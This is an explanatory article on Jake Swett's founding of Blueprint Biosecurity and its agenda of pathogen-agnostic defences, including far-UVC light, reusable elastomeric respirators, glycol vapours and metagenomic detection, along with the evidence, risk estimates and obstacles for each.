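# Jake Swett and the founding agenda of Blueprint Biosecurity

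## Why did Jake Swett start Blueprint Biosecurity?

Blueprint Biosecurity is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that works to prevent pandemics, especially airborne ones. Jake (Jacob) Swett, a nanotechnologist, started it in 2023 and is its executive director. Its staff take up one defence at a time, write a long report (a "Blueprint") on what researchers know about it and what blocks its use, and then fund or organise work to remove the obstacles. On its Global Health Technologies Coalition membership page, *Blueprint Biosecurity*, the organisation describes these reports as roadmaps for speeding up countermeasures and making them less risky to develop.

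Public discussion of pandemic preparedness usually centres on medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Developers normally make these for one pathogen or one family of pathogens, so someone has to identify the germ before the right product can reach patients. Physical defences act on the air, surfaces or breath that passes between people. A good filter catches a particle carrying measles virus as readily as one carrying a virus nobody has sequenced. Specialists call such defences pathogen-agnostic, or threat-agnostic, because they work without anyone knowing which germ is spreading or whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. The term also applies to detection. Blueprint Biosecurity's undated call for research proposals, *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP*, offers money for better ways to find unknown pathogens by sequencing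 all the genetic material in a sample.

Blueprint Biosecurity works mostly on three physical defences. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of roughly 200 to 235 nanometres that inactivates germs. Swett explained to Patrick McKenzie in the podcast *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett* that proteins in the outer layer of skin absorb most of the light's energy before it can damage human DNA. Elastomeric respirators are reusable, rubber-like half masks with replaceable filters, which workers can wear instead of disposable N95s. Researchers are also studying glycol vapours, which come from common compounds such as triethylene glycol, as a way to disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

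### From nanotechnology to biosecurity

Swett grew up wanting to be an astrophysicist. He took bachelor's degrees in physics and applied mathematics at Missouri State University and went to work for the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, where he moved into nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. One of his projects was a membrane for removing salt from water. In a first-person profile, Roots of Progress' *Jake Swett*, he recalls that it worked but cost a hundred times too much to be practical. He also learned that water problems often depend on law and public policy, and that side of them fascinated him.

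Swett told this anecdote himself, years later and without technical detail, but it fairly closely resembles the method Blueprint later used. A Blueprint starts with a defence that already works to some degree and examines why hardly anyone uses it. The reasons tend to include price, regulation and missing evidence as well as engineering.

Swett then did a doctorate in nanotechnology at the University of Oxford, where he researched molecular diagnostics and nanoelectronics. He gained new tools, but the experience put him off an academic career. He writes in the Roots of Progress profile that universities lacked the incentives to apply technology to large practical problems, and that many of those problems were too big for a single laboratory.

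By then he had already begun to work on biosecurity. According to an older biography, Institute for Progress' *Jacob Swett*, he co-founded altLabs, a research nonprofit for biosecurity technology, while he was still a doctoral candidate and held a research post at Lockheed Martin. The think tank's newer page, *Jake Swett*, also lists him as a former chief technology officer of a start-up that combined semiconductor electronics with synthetic biology to make sensors. It lists fellowships at the Foresight Institute, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks, on subjects including disease surveillance and biological weapons.

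Nearly all of this technical work concerned finding and identifying pathogens. Neither biography lists respirators or air disinfection among Swett's research interests. Those subjects seem to have become prominent in his work during the pandemic, when he took on a much broader assignment.

### The Apollo Program for Biodefense

The assignment came from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private body of former senior officials and legislators that has advised the US government on biological threats since 2014. Former senator Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, chaired it at the time. In January 2021 it published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, a plan to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The commissioners wanted the United States to be able to trace any new pathogen from its source, send rapid tests to every household within days of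 detection, and develop and roll out vaccines in weeks. They named the plan after the moon program and argued that their goal was easier because much of the necessary science already existed.

The Commission estimated that the most ambitious version of the programme would cost about $10 billion a year. It compared this with an estimate that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion. A decade of the programme would cost less than one per cent of that. The comparison strongly supports spending something on prevention, but it is weaker support for this particular budget because the Commission published no breakdown by technology and no estimate of how much each one would lower the risk.

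The plan had fifteen technology priorities:

- Four concerned vaccines and drugs: a candidate vaccine for a prototype virus in each of the 25 viral families known to infect people, drugs that work against several pathogens, flexible factories, and patches, sprays or pills to replace needles.
- Seven concerned detection and data, among them cheap genetic sequencing, home tests and a national forecasting centre.
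- Two concerned laboratory safety and the deterrence of attackers.
- Two concerned physical defences: better personal protective equipment (PPE) and "pathogen transmission suppression in the built environment".

Blueprint's early agenda grew out of the last two. The Commission wrote that existing PPE burdens its users, fits many people badly and is seldom reusable. It asked for equipment that workers could sterilise and reuse, that manufacturers could produce quickly from widely available materials, and that would also protect other people from the wearer. To achieve this, it proposed prizes, research grants, advance purchase commitments and common standards for measuring how well each device performs.

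Transmission suppression means reducing how many people each infected person infects. If that number stays below one, the outbreak shrinks. The Commission pointed out that engineers had made buildings robust against fires and earthquakes but had done little to protect against germs. It recommended investing in affordable air filtration and sterilisation, airflow design, and self-sterilising surfaces. Pilot studies in high-risk places would come first, then tax credits and grants, and finally regulation for measures that had proved effective. On this argument, defences built into a room also work before anyone has detected an outbreak, without requiring people to change their behaviour.

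The Commission named neither far-UVC nor glycol vapours in its 2021 Apollo plan, and the plan's closest entry was a general one on air sterilisation. In the Roots of Progress profile, Swett describes the plan as a roadmap for using "technologies like Far-UVC", but that description reflects a choice Blueprint made later, when it selected specific technologies from the plan's category of neglected defences.

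Blueprint inherited two of the Commission's priorities. To develop the list, Commission staff interviewed 66 experts and held four online roundtables in September 2020, one of them on PPE and buildings. They used no quantitative methods, so the list reflects expert judgement gathered during a respiratory pandemic.

Swett says that he led the project. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense supports his account in its acknowledgements, thanking him "for his leadership" ahead of eleven others who helped gather information and expertise. He was formally a consultant, as was Jassi Pannu, a physician who helped draft the report, according to Institute for Progress' *Jassi Pannu*. Swett had also done research related to one of the other priorities. He co-wrote a 2020 paper on using machine learning to trace engineered DNA to its makers, which the Commission cited in its section on deterring attackers.

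### What became of the plan

At first the Apollo programme appeared to have won government support. In September 2021 the Biden administration issued its American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, and within days the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense commended it as a bold investment in the kind of effort that Apollo had described. Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Blueprint Biosecurity*, says that the President's former science adviser named Apollo as an inspiration for the plan and for an $88 billion budget request. This claim is second-hand and comes from an organisation making the case for Swett's nonprofit, but the timing and the overlap in ambition make it plausible. The Commission's own statement does not claim authorship of the plan.

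The $88 billion was only a budget request. At the Commission's rate, it would have paid for nearly nine years of Apollo, yet the Commission's leaders kept campaigning as if their proposal still lacked a sponsor. In April 2022, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Athena Agenda* (2022) added recommendations for carrying out the original plan, this time named the federal bodies that should be responsible for each part, and again praised Swett's leadership. That summer, Ridge and Asha George, the Commission's executive director, argued for the programme again in The New Atlantis' *The Case for a Pandemic Moonshot*. They now wrote of reaching the goal in ten years, which implied a target date of 2032 instead of 2030. In written testimony to Congress the following February, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2023) argued that adopting its recommendations would have greatly helped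 to keep COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic.

Parts of the agenda did advance. Pannu and Swett noted in their New York Times essay *What if There Was Never a Pandemic Again?* (2023) that by May 2023 the government was investing in vaccine patches and nasal sprays, one of the agenda's medical items, and had declared better ventilation a priority. But the official goal for indoor air was modest, and they doubted that bringing old filtration systems up to the current standard would be enough to prevent a pandemic. These steps fell well short of the single programme the Commission had asked for, with a dedicated White House official in charge, its own multi-year funding and a unified budget across agencies.

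The wider complaint has persisted. In 2024 the Commission updated its national strategy with thirty-six recommended steps, according to the Atlantic Council's *About the Commission*. In autumn 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, convened a new working group on gaps in American biodefence, according to its *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*.

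### The founding

Swett writes in the Roots of Progress profile that he started Blueprint to put the Apollo report's ideas into practice himself, after little progress had been made on them. MATS's *Jacob Swett (Jake)*, a biography on the website of a research-training programme, says he founded the organisation "directly after" the Apollo work. But the first known grant to Blueprint came more than two and a half years after the report and some sixteen months after its sequel, Athena.

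Blueprint Biosecurity most likely took shape between late May and August 2023. The New York Times essay of 28 May 2023 identifies Swett as an adviser to Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) and does not mention Blueprint, although a newspaper byline cannot rule out a slightly earlier start. Open Philanthropy then made a small first grant to what it called "a new nonprofit", and its *Blueprint Biosecurity General Support* (2024) dates that grant to August 2023. Swett was already advising a large funder interested in the subject, which suggests a practical reason for starting Blueprint that his own account leaves out.

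Swett is the only founder on record. The MATS biography, McKenzie's introduction to the podcast and the author note to Swett and Patel's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* all call him the founder, and none mentions a co-founder.

Government inaction explains why Swett wanted to act, and *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, an article by Blueprint's staff in Works in Progress, explains why he thought a nonprofit could help, at least in the case of far-UVC. If one lamp manufacturer paid for expensive clinical research, every competitor would benefit, so no company has good reason to pay. Academic groups study the lamps separately, without a common goal. Cautious institutions, whose approval would persuade the public, expect a standard of evidence that no for-profit firm can afford to produce. On this view, the field lacked a coordinator between researchers, industry and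 those institutions, and Blueprint set out to become one.

The argument fits Swett's career, in which he had seen a working membrane fail because it cost too much and had decided that single laboratories were too small for the problems he cared about. It also leaves a large role for government, since a small nonprofit can commission a safety study but cannot refit a country's schools and hospitals, so Swett has kept pressing the federal government to act. In August 2023, the month of Blueprint's first grant, the Institute for Progress published his essay urging ARPA-H, the government's new health research agency, to concentrate on pandemic prevention. He and his co-author Aman Patel have since argued for loosening the constraints on the federal body that coordinates medical countermeasures.

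## Why did it choose defences that work against any airborne germ?

Swett argues by analogy with sanitation. In their New York Times essay, Pannu and Swett write that plague used to return to England about every 30 years, killing a fifth or more of London's people each time. In the 1800s, a cholera pandemic began every decade or two. Richer countries then built sewers, cleaned their tap water and put screens on their windows. These measures hold back many diseases at once, "without our needing to know each pathogen's name".

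Nobody did the same for air, and clean water, hands, food and surfaces did not stop the COVID-19 virus from spreading on aeroplanes and in crowded bars, often before infected people felt ill. Swett told McKenzie that rich countries have more or less solved bacterial diseases and those carried by water, food and insects, which leaves respiratory viruses as the main exception. Blueprint instead defines the gap by how diseases spread, in a statement of its approach that the reference site Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026. The statement includes tuberculosis, an airborne bacterial disease that kills 1.6 million people a year, alongside COVID-19 and influenza. This definition is more accurate, since tuberculosis has persisted despite decades of antibiotics.

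The analogy has limits. Pannu and Swett include smallpox among the old scourges, but a vaccine made for that one virus ended it. Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire-fighting* (2022), an essay that Swett lists on his Roots of Progress page, explains why that success is hard to repeat: smallpox had no animal host, mutated slowly, caused distinctive symptoms and spread only from people who had them. Also, one treatment plant can clean the water for a whole city, whereas air has to be cleaned separately in each room.

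Fire is a closer parallel, and both essays use it. According to Works in Progress, Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection and prevention in 2014, and only $40 billion of that went directly to fire departments. Much of the rest paid for safer buildings and products. Swett expects air disinfection to spread much as fire safety did. Insurers would reward it first, then courts would hold owners liable for going without it, and finally regulators would require it.

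### How air disinfection fell out of favour

Until the late nineteenth century, many people blamed disease on miasma, or bad air, and health officials promoted ventilation. In the Roots of Progress profile, Swett writes that the discovery of bacteria led officials to focus on water instead. He gave McKenzie a more complicated account, in which the miasma theory had itself prompted much of the work on water, because sewage stank. Once scientists had discredited the theory, anyone who suggested that a germ travelled through the air seemed to be reviving it.

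William and Mildred Wells, married scientists, helped to change that in the 1930s with studies showing that germs could spread through the air. People have used germicidal ultraviolet light against airborne infection since then, according to Berkeley Lab's *Air Disinfection*. By the 1940s researchers were also releasing disinfectant vapours into rooms and oiling floors to keep dust down.

The Second World War sped up this research and then, by Swett's account, helped to end it. Governments classified some of the work, and some went into biological weapons programmes. Penicillin became widely available at the end of the war. Doctors could watch it cure a patient, but they could see a lamp's benefit only in statistics about people who had not fallen ill. Vaccines against polio and measles drew still more researchers away. Physicians took over from sanitary engineers, and by the 1960s many experts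 thought infectious disease was almost beaten. Swett admits he would probably have changed fields too.

Disappointing results also played a part. Some early trials of ultraviolet light in schools found large reductions in disease, but later ones did not control well enough for infections caught elsewhere. Children who rode crowded buses home to crowded housing still fell ill. Swett thinks that ultraviolet light works and that these later trials were poorly designed. Their results could also mean that cleaning the air in one place achieves little when people mix in many others.

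A few specialists kept working on the subject, and drug-resistant tuberculosis revived some interest in it, but the old opposition persisted. In 2020 the World Health Organization stated emphatically that COVID-19 was not airborne (Zimmer and Gutman, 2026), and the Virginia Tech researcher Linsey Marr helped lead the effort to correct that statement.

### The risk figures

Swett told McKenzie that people wrongly think of pandemics as once-in-a-century events. He put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent, citing "rigorous analyses" that he did not name, and added, "That's a 30% chance each decade."

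The decade figure is slightly too high. Ten years at 3 per cent gives an expected 0.3 pandemics, but some decades would have more than one, so the chance of at least one is lower. That chance is 1 minus the probability of ten years without a pandemic. At 2 per cent a year it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and at 3 per cent it is about 26 per cent. A 30 per cent chance per decade would need a yearly risk of about 3.5 per cent. His main point still holds, because a once-in-a-century risk is only about 10 per cent per decade.

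History provides a rough check on the yearly figure. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, put deaths at 50 million from the 1918 influenza and roughly 40 million from HIV, and Blueprint uses an estimate of 27 million for COVID-19. Three such pandemics in about 125 years is a rate of 2.4 per cent a year, within Swett's range. Excluding HIV, which does not spread through the air, lowers the rate to 1.6 per cent. Swett's range may therefore be a little high for the kind of pandemic his tools could stop, though two events are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

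Swett also claims that pandemics, on average, cost more per year than ordinary respiratory disease. He puts the cost of ordinary respiratory disease in the United States in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The average yearly cost of pandemics comes from multiplying the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19, which Works in Progress also uses, by the yearly risk of a pandemic.

| Yearly chance | Chance of at least one in ten years | Averaged US cost per year |
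|---|---|---|
| 1% (once a century) | 10% | $160 billion |
| 1.6% (airborne pandemics since 1900) | 15% | $260 billion |
| 2% (Swett's lower figure) | 18% | $320 billion |
| 3% (Swett's upper figure) | 26% | $480 billion |

On Swett's figures, the averaged cost of pandemics is probably larger than the cost of ordinary disease. His statement that it "far dominates everything else" is harder to support, unless ordinary disease costs close to $100 billion. The two totals may also differ in what they count, such as whether they include the value of lives lost. The benefit of a defence depends on how much of the risk it removes. If lamps across the country made a pandemic one tenth less likely, the benefit would be $32 billion to $48 billion a year, but nobody yet knows whether a tenth is the right fraction.

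The calculation affects who should pay. A school that installs lamps may have fewer absences, but almost all the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to other people. Swett therefore expects the first buyers to be those who save money on everyday illness, and hopes that governments or philanthropists will pay to protect critical places in advance.

### From the argument to the priorities

Blueprint divides its work mainly into collective and individual protection, according to the statement that Longterm Wiki copied. Collective protection means cleaning the shared air in buildings. Individual protection means making sure critical workers have enough good reusable respirators in a major airborne outbreak.

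Within collective protection, Blueprint separates technologies that people could use every day from those suited only to a new crisis. Everyday use can pay for itself by preventing colds and flu. Technologies kept for emergencies can be noisier or less convenient, but someone has to recognise the emergency and switch them on.

Far-UVC is the clearest candidate for everyday use. Swett would start with places where many people meet outside their usual circles, such as classrooms, restaurants, gyms and public transport. He told McKenzie that exercise can raise the risk of infection more than tenfold because people breathe harder. Lamps would not have to go everywhere, since a growing outbreak starts to shrink if the average number of people each patient infects falls from 1.02 to 0.98.

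Respirators are a backup if the shared defences fail or were never installed. Works in Progress' fire essay, whose writer managed fresh fruit supplies for a large British supermarket during COVID-19, describes it as lucky that food and other essential services kept running. With a deadlier virus, warehouse staff, drivers and power workers might have refused to come to work. Protecting them with respirators would keep a society supplied while the disease was still spreading.

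### The case for glycol vapours

Manufacturers put glycols in products from antifreeze to toothpaste. Three of them (propylene, dipropylene and triethylene glycol) disinfect even when the vapour is too thin to see or smell. They appeal partly because they are cheap. Triethylene glycol would cost about 10 to 50 cents a day for a room of 1,000 square feet, or roughly $37 to $183 a year, while Swett puts the present cost of far-UVC for a classroom at a little over $1,000 a year. Fog machines already emit similar compounds, so suppliers might be able to expand quickly in an emergency.

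Much of the evidence is old. Over three winters between 1941 and 1944, doctors at a children's hospital compared wards that had glycol vapour in the air with wards that did not. The treated wards had 96 per cent fewer colds, and 90 per cent fewer throat, ear and airway infections as a group. A bibliography from the US Environmental Protection Agency lists laboratory studies from the same period by O. H. Robertson, T. T. Puck, W. Lester and others, including one in 1949 on how fast triethylene glycol killed microorganisms in small airborne droplets. In more recent laboratory work, propylene glycol vapour destroyed the infectivity of influenza A and the COVID-19 virus in airborne droplets.

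The hospital results are striking, but they probably overstate what the vapours would do elsewhere, because children on a ward spend nearly all their time in the treated air, unlike the pupils who caught infections on the bus. Swett says research standards were different then, and treats the trial as a sign of what might be possible.

During COVID-19 the EPA granted Georgia and Tennessee emergency exemptions for Grignard Pure, a triethylene glycol product, but required operators to monitor the amount in the air and post signs at every entrance. The exemptions later covered six states. The agency also tested the product in a sealed chamber against MS2, a virus that infects bacteria. Some droplets settle on the floor during such a test, so its researchers placed small test surfaces at five spots there to distinguish settling from loss of infectivity. A chamber test of this kind can show that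 a vapour inactivates a virus in the air, but not how many people would avoid infection in a school or an office.

Emanuel Goldman, a microbiologist at Rutgers, and several colleagues think the case for triethylene glycol is already strong enough, and have called for the government to approve it as an antiviral. In Rutgers' *A Chemical That Kills Viruses Could Have Saved Lives During Pandemic*, Goldman says that it could prevent most colds and flu, which goes well beyond what any modern trial has shown. BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds people in biosecurity, is more cautious. In *Systematically de-risk glycol vapors for blocking indoor airborne transmission*, it argues that the vapours can probably kill germs at scale, but that nobody has done the work on safety, efficacy and deployment to confirm it. It estimates that a focused team could settle the main doubts in 18 to 24 months for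 a few million dollars.

BlueDot is cautious about safety even though the EPA already regards triethylene glycol as safe for people. A theatre audience breathes stage fog for an evening, but widespread use would expose children, the elderly and people with asthma for years. Researchers also do not know exactly how the vapours inactivate germs. The infectious disease physician Curtis Donskey says that the vapours work especially well on enveloped viruses, such as influenza and coronaviruses, which have a fatty outer coat. The vapours are therefore "pathogen-agnostic" only to a degree, because they have to inactivate germs, which a filter does not, and some germs are harder to inactivate.

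### Detection and engineered pathogens

Blueprint issued its call for detection research, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, in July 2026. It offered up to $5 million for improving metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or a nasal swab. Applicants could propose software that recognises dangerous sequences, laboratory methods that make rare pathogens easier to find, or models of where to sample and how much to sequence. Blueprint strongly prefers projects that deliver within 12 months. SecureBio Detection, which runs this kind of monitoring, helped develop the call, and Swett is leading the evaluation with Lennart Justen, a non-resident fellow at Blueprint.

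The call widens Blueprint's programme, which Blueprint had described months earlier as mainly collective and individual protection. It is less of a departure for Swett. He and Pannu had praised metagenomic sequencing in 2023, and the Institute for Progress lists among his work a paper on pandemic diagnostics that it published in November 2024, which set the goal of deploying tests within days of detecting an outbreak. His research-training stream at MATS now also accepts projects on diagnostics, biosurveillance and nasal sprays. Sequencing is pathogen-agnostic too, but it does not by itself stop transmission. The common aim of Blueprint's work is now closer to readiness for unknown pathogens than to clean air alone.

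The call also contains Blueprint's most specific request about artificial intelligence, for tools that can flag signs of genetic engineering or sequences that appear to be AI-designed. It lists novel and engineered pathogens among the "key drivers of pandemic risk". Swett and Patel likewise write that progress in synthetic biology and AI may give bad actors new ways to attack. They complain that much federal biodefence money can go only to countermeasures against an official list of known threats, which officials have been slow to update. Swett told McKenzie that engineered biology might be pushing the risk above his figure of 2 to 3 per cent, though he did not say by how much. He mentioned state weapons programmes, laboratory leaks and bioterrorists.

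These remarks add to a case that Swett built mainly on natural disease. His 2023 essay with Pannu mentions neither AI nor deliberate attack. Scharfman and Strahle, writing for BlueDot, instead make AI-enabled engineered pathogens their primary concern, ahead of natural ones. Swett's argument does not depend on that ranking. If engineered threats are growing, defences that require no prior knowledge of the germ become more valuable, but influenza and the risk of another natural pandemic would justify working on those defences anyway.

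### How well does the argument hold up?

Pannu and Swett's essay supports physical defences alongside sequencing, vaccines that cover whole families of viruses, and patches or sprays that people could give themselves, but it does not show that physical defences should come first. Swett claims more narrowly that extra money should go further on measures other than pharmaceuticals, because pharmaceuticals have already attracted large investments and the other measures have had less attention. Swett and Patel add that transmission suppression is missing from the federal government's advanced research portfolio. That complaint has weakened somewhat, because by June 2026 the government was spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026).

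The speed of an outbreak is a stronger reason for physical defences. The European think tank CFG presents these tools as protection for the period between detecting a pathogen and having a vaccine, which governments and developers hope to shorten to 100 days. In early 2020, COVID-19 infections in Hubei doubled about every two and a half days. At that pace, infections would double 40 times in 100 days. An unchecked outbreak could reach everyone long before the first dose, so early detection helps only if people can then slow the spread.

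Installation is a more serious difficulty, because lamps protect people only once they are in place. To stop an outbreak from growing, defences must block a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each patient would otherwise infect. For a virus with an R of 3, that is two thirds. For measles, which Pannu and Swett name as a target and which has an R of around 15 in a population without immunity, it is about 93 per cent. Lamps in public buildings could hardly achieve that alone, since people also infect each other at home. Swett proposes combining far-UVC with ventilation and filtration, and letting savings on everyday illness pay for much of the installation before a pandemic comes. Respirators, and perhaps glycol vapours, could fill some of the gaps because people can stockpile them. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on the everyday benefits being large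 enough to persuade buyers.

Finally, clean air does little against diseases that spread in other ways, such as HIV, cholera and malaria. Blueprint replies that sanitation and insect control already deal with many of these diseases where governments provide them, while airborne germs can spread exceptionally fast. By its figures, the Omicron variant infected about 125 million people within ten weeks of being identified. That is a good reason for a small organisation to specialise, but not for a government to neglect the other routes. There is also some doubt about respiratory infections carried by larger droplets. Works in Progress noted in 2022 that researchers still had to find out how well far-UVC works against them.

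## What is a "Blueprint", and what did the first ones find?

A Blueprint gathers questions such as how well far-UVC works against larger droplets. To write one, Swett's staff review the published research, interview specialists and recommend a way past each obstacle, whether it is missing evidence, unclear regulation or a weak market. Many policy reports stop there, but Blueprint Biosecurity also writes calls for proposals, chooses researchers and pays them to fill the gaps.

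The first part took nearly two years and hundreds of interviews for far-UVC, according to Blueprint's project description, which Longterm Wiki copied. Richard Williamson, whom Swett credits with much of the work, announced a preprint on 10 March 2025 in Works in Progress. Blueprint took public comments for a month and released the final version, almost 300 pages long, on 5 June. *Lighting The Way* (2025), an outside commentary in Pandora Report, lists ten recommendations on research priorities, safety and standards, and long-term strategy.

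The format risks bias, because an organisation that assesses a technology and also runs a programme to spread it has reason to be optimistic about it. Blueprint introduced its far-UVC research programme, AIR, on 31 March 2025, while the preprint was still open for comment. Reviewers could still improve the plan, but Blueprint had already decided to go ahead with it.

### Respirators

In 2024, Blueprint published its respirator report, *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE*, with Gryphon Scientific, a research consultancy. The report takes a feasible worst-case pathogen as its standard and argues that nobody had properly worked out what protection against one would require. Good filtration in a laboratory isn't enough, because awkward designs often reduced the protection workers actually got during COVID-19 and made their jobs harder. Vital workers also need access to the equipment.

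Disposable masks make that last condition very hard to meet. If a million essential workers each used one N95 per shift for 250 shifts a year, they would need 250 million masks in a year when every other country was trying to buy them too. A government can stockpile that many in advance, but they expire after about five years. Figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* show that elastomeric respirators reduce the need to roughly one device per worker.

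| | Disposable N95 | Elastomeric respirator |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $1 | $20 to $40 |
| Service life | Made for single use | Thousands of shifts |
| Shelf life | About 5 years | Often 10 years for the facepiece, 5 for the filters |
| Storage space for an equivalent supply | 100% | 1.5% |

At these prices, a reusable respirator pays for itself after 20 to 40 shifts, not counting spare filters. The million workers would need $20 million to $40 million worth of respirators instead of $250 million worth of N95s, and a warehouse could hold about 67 times as much protection. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that elastomeric respirators protect better and that workers prefer them in risky environments. It credits its chart of stockpile sizes to Blueprint's report, so it does not independently confirm the storage advantage. Still, the economic case would hold even if any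 one of these numbers were far off. The practical side is harder, because someone has to get each respirator to the right worker, check that it fits and arrange for cleaning.

### How far-UVC kills germs and spares skin

Germicidal ultraviolet light breaks bonds in the DNA or RNA that a germ needs to reproduce. Conventional lamps, which emit at 254 nanometres, can also burn people's skin and eyes, so installers aim them across the top of a room or hide them in ducts. Far-UVC lamps can shine on people directly because the outer skin absorbs their light. *Far-UVC light* (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018) explains that the light can still penetrate bacteria and viruses because they are at most about a micrometre across.

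Most far-UVC lamps contain krypton and chlorine and emit mainly at 222 nanometres, with a little light at longer and more harmful wavelengths. Manufacturers have to filter that part out. Poorly filtered lamps can redden skin, according to a review from the charity adviser Founders Pledge by Rosie Bettle and Christian Ruhl (2023), *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?*

### Where the figure of 184 air changes comes from

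The first evidence in Williamson's article comes from Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*. They fixed five lamps to the ceiling of a sealed 32-cubic-metre chamber in Leeds, about the size of a small bedroom. They then sprayed in the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously, much as an infectious person would breathe out germs. After an hour, the number of live bacteria in the air had levelled off. When the researchers switched on the lamps, the number fell by 98.4 per cent and settled there.

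They also expressed this as 184 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), a conversion that depends on the chamber's own ventilation of three air changes an hour. At a steady level, germs leave the air as fast as they enter it, so doubling the rate of removal halves the concentration. In symbols:

C / C_uv = (N + N_uv) / N

C and C_uv are the concentrations before and after the lamps go on, N is the ventilation rate, and N_uv is the equivalent ventilation the lamps add. Since 1.6 per cent of the bacteria remained, total removal must have been 1/0.016, or 62.5, times as fast as before. Three air changes times 62.5 is 187.5, and subtracting the original three gives an N_uv of about 184.

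When the measured reduction is close to 100 per cent, a small error in it produces a large error in eACH. A 98 per cent reduction would mean 147 eACH, and a 99 per cent reduction would mean 297. Eadie and colleagues therefore give a range of 128 to 322.

Williamson writes that the lamps operated within safe exposure limits, but they met only one of the two main guidelines. Someone standing directly under a lamp for eight hours would have received 415 millijoules per square centimetre at head height. That is below the American limit for skin, 478, but far above the limit of 23 set by the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection. When the researchers dimmed the lamps to roughly the international limit, the reduction was 92 per cent, or 35 eACH. That is still seven times the five air changes per hour that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, and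 more than twice what a powerful portable filter would deliver in the same chamber.

The test was conservative in using *S. aureus*, which is harder to inactivate with far-UVC than influenza or the common human coronaviruses. But the small chamber and well-mixed air favored far-UVC, and the researchers warn that reductions in real rooms could be significantly lower. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) later tested four ceiling lamps in a working room where staff cleaned mouse cages, and found another large reduction, this time in an airborne virus.

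Modelling of an ordinary room gives much lower numbers. Jeff Kaufman, an advocate of the lamps, calculated in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* that one $500 lamp in a 30-square-metre room would provide a median of 11.6 eACH across 25 bacteria and viruses. The results for individual germs ranged from 0.4 to 44, so although far-UVC may be pathogen-agnostic, its effectiveness varies about a hundredfold.

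### Doses, safety and ozone

Blueprint compares the first stage of its research plan to early drug trials, which look for the right dose and for side effects. The dose is uncertain partly because laboratory droplets differ from breath. In Leeds, the bacteria were suspended in distilled water, but people breathe out traces of saliva and mucus, which contain proteins that absorb far-UVC. This absorption protects skin, but it could also shield a virus inside a droplet. Eadie and colleagues added one per cent serum and saw no significant effect, which is reassuring, though dilute serum is a poor substitute for mucus.

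Swett told McKenzie that the available data show no significant harm to skin or eyes from far-UVC. Researchers have exposed mice for eight hours a day for more than a year, and some have exposed themselves to doses far above the guidelines. Bettle and Ruhl broadly agree, and put the chance that someone will discover a health risk serious enough to halt full-room far-UVC at about 15 per cent. Much of their doubt concerns eyes and the groups that small studies miss, such as people with fragile skin or dry eyes. Most of the evidence on eyes comes from rodents, and cataracts would take years to appear.

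Swett wants to start long-term studies now, so that the data exist by the time cautious buyers ask for them. Blueprint's first request for proposals concerned eye irritation, according to Longview Philanthropy, one of its funders. The American exposure limit for eyes is about a third of the limit for skin, so it may well determine how bright the lamps can be.

Ozone is a harder problem because the light itself produces it. At 222 nanometres, ultraviolet light splits oxygen molecules, creating ozone that reacts with vapours from sources such as cleaning products to form fine particles. In late 2022 Jose-Luis Jimenez, a co-author of a modelling study, suggested that deaths from these particles might be comparable in number to the COVID-19 deaths the lamps would prevent. Bettle and Ruhl criticised that estimate for including only COVID-19 and influenza, and for assuming that lamps in one per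 cent of indoor spaces would prevent one per cent of deaths. Lamps in crowded places could prevent a much larger share by breaking chains of infection. But the two reviewers remained concerned about ozone.

The trade-off is sharper in poorly ventilated rooms, which have the most to gain from disinfection but also build up the most ozone. Blueprint's report covers ways to limit ozone and makes indoor air chemistry a research priority. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter in a conference room*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) have since moved beyond computer models by running commercial lamps in a small meeting room with only 1.3 air changes an hour.

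The light can also damage plastics. Bettle and Ruhl cite a 2023 study of bus interiors in which, after the equivalent of about six years of intermittent disinfection, some materials lost up to 26 per cent of their ability to stretch before breaking. Lamps that stayed on all day would presumably do more damage. This matters most in hospitals, which have expensive plastic-cased equipment and are among the most likely early customers.

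### Nobody to approve the lamps, and nobody to pay for the proof

Anyone can buy a far-UVC lamp, whereas a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes American regulation of far-UVC as messy because no authority has clear jurisdiction.

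Swett says that this freedom looks attractive at first but becomes an obstacle. If one worried person in a large company or school district objects to the lamps, the lamps' supporters can point to scientific papers but not to an official decision. McKenzie adds that such organisations employ people to check fire extinguishers but have no director of air quality. Swett thinks the field will have to recreate the reassurance that FDA approval provides, with evidence strong enough to satisfy many different buyers.

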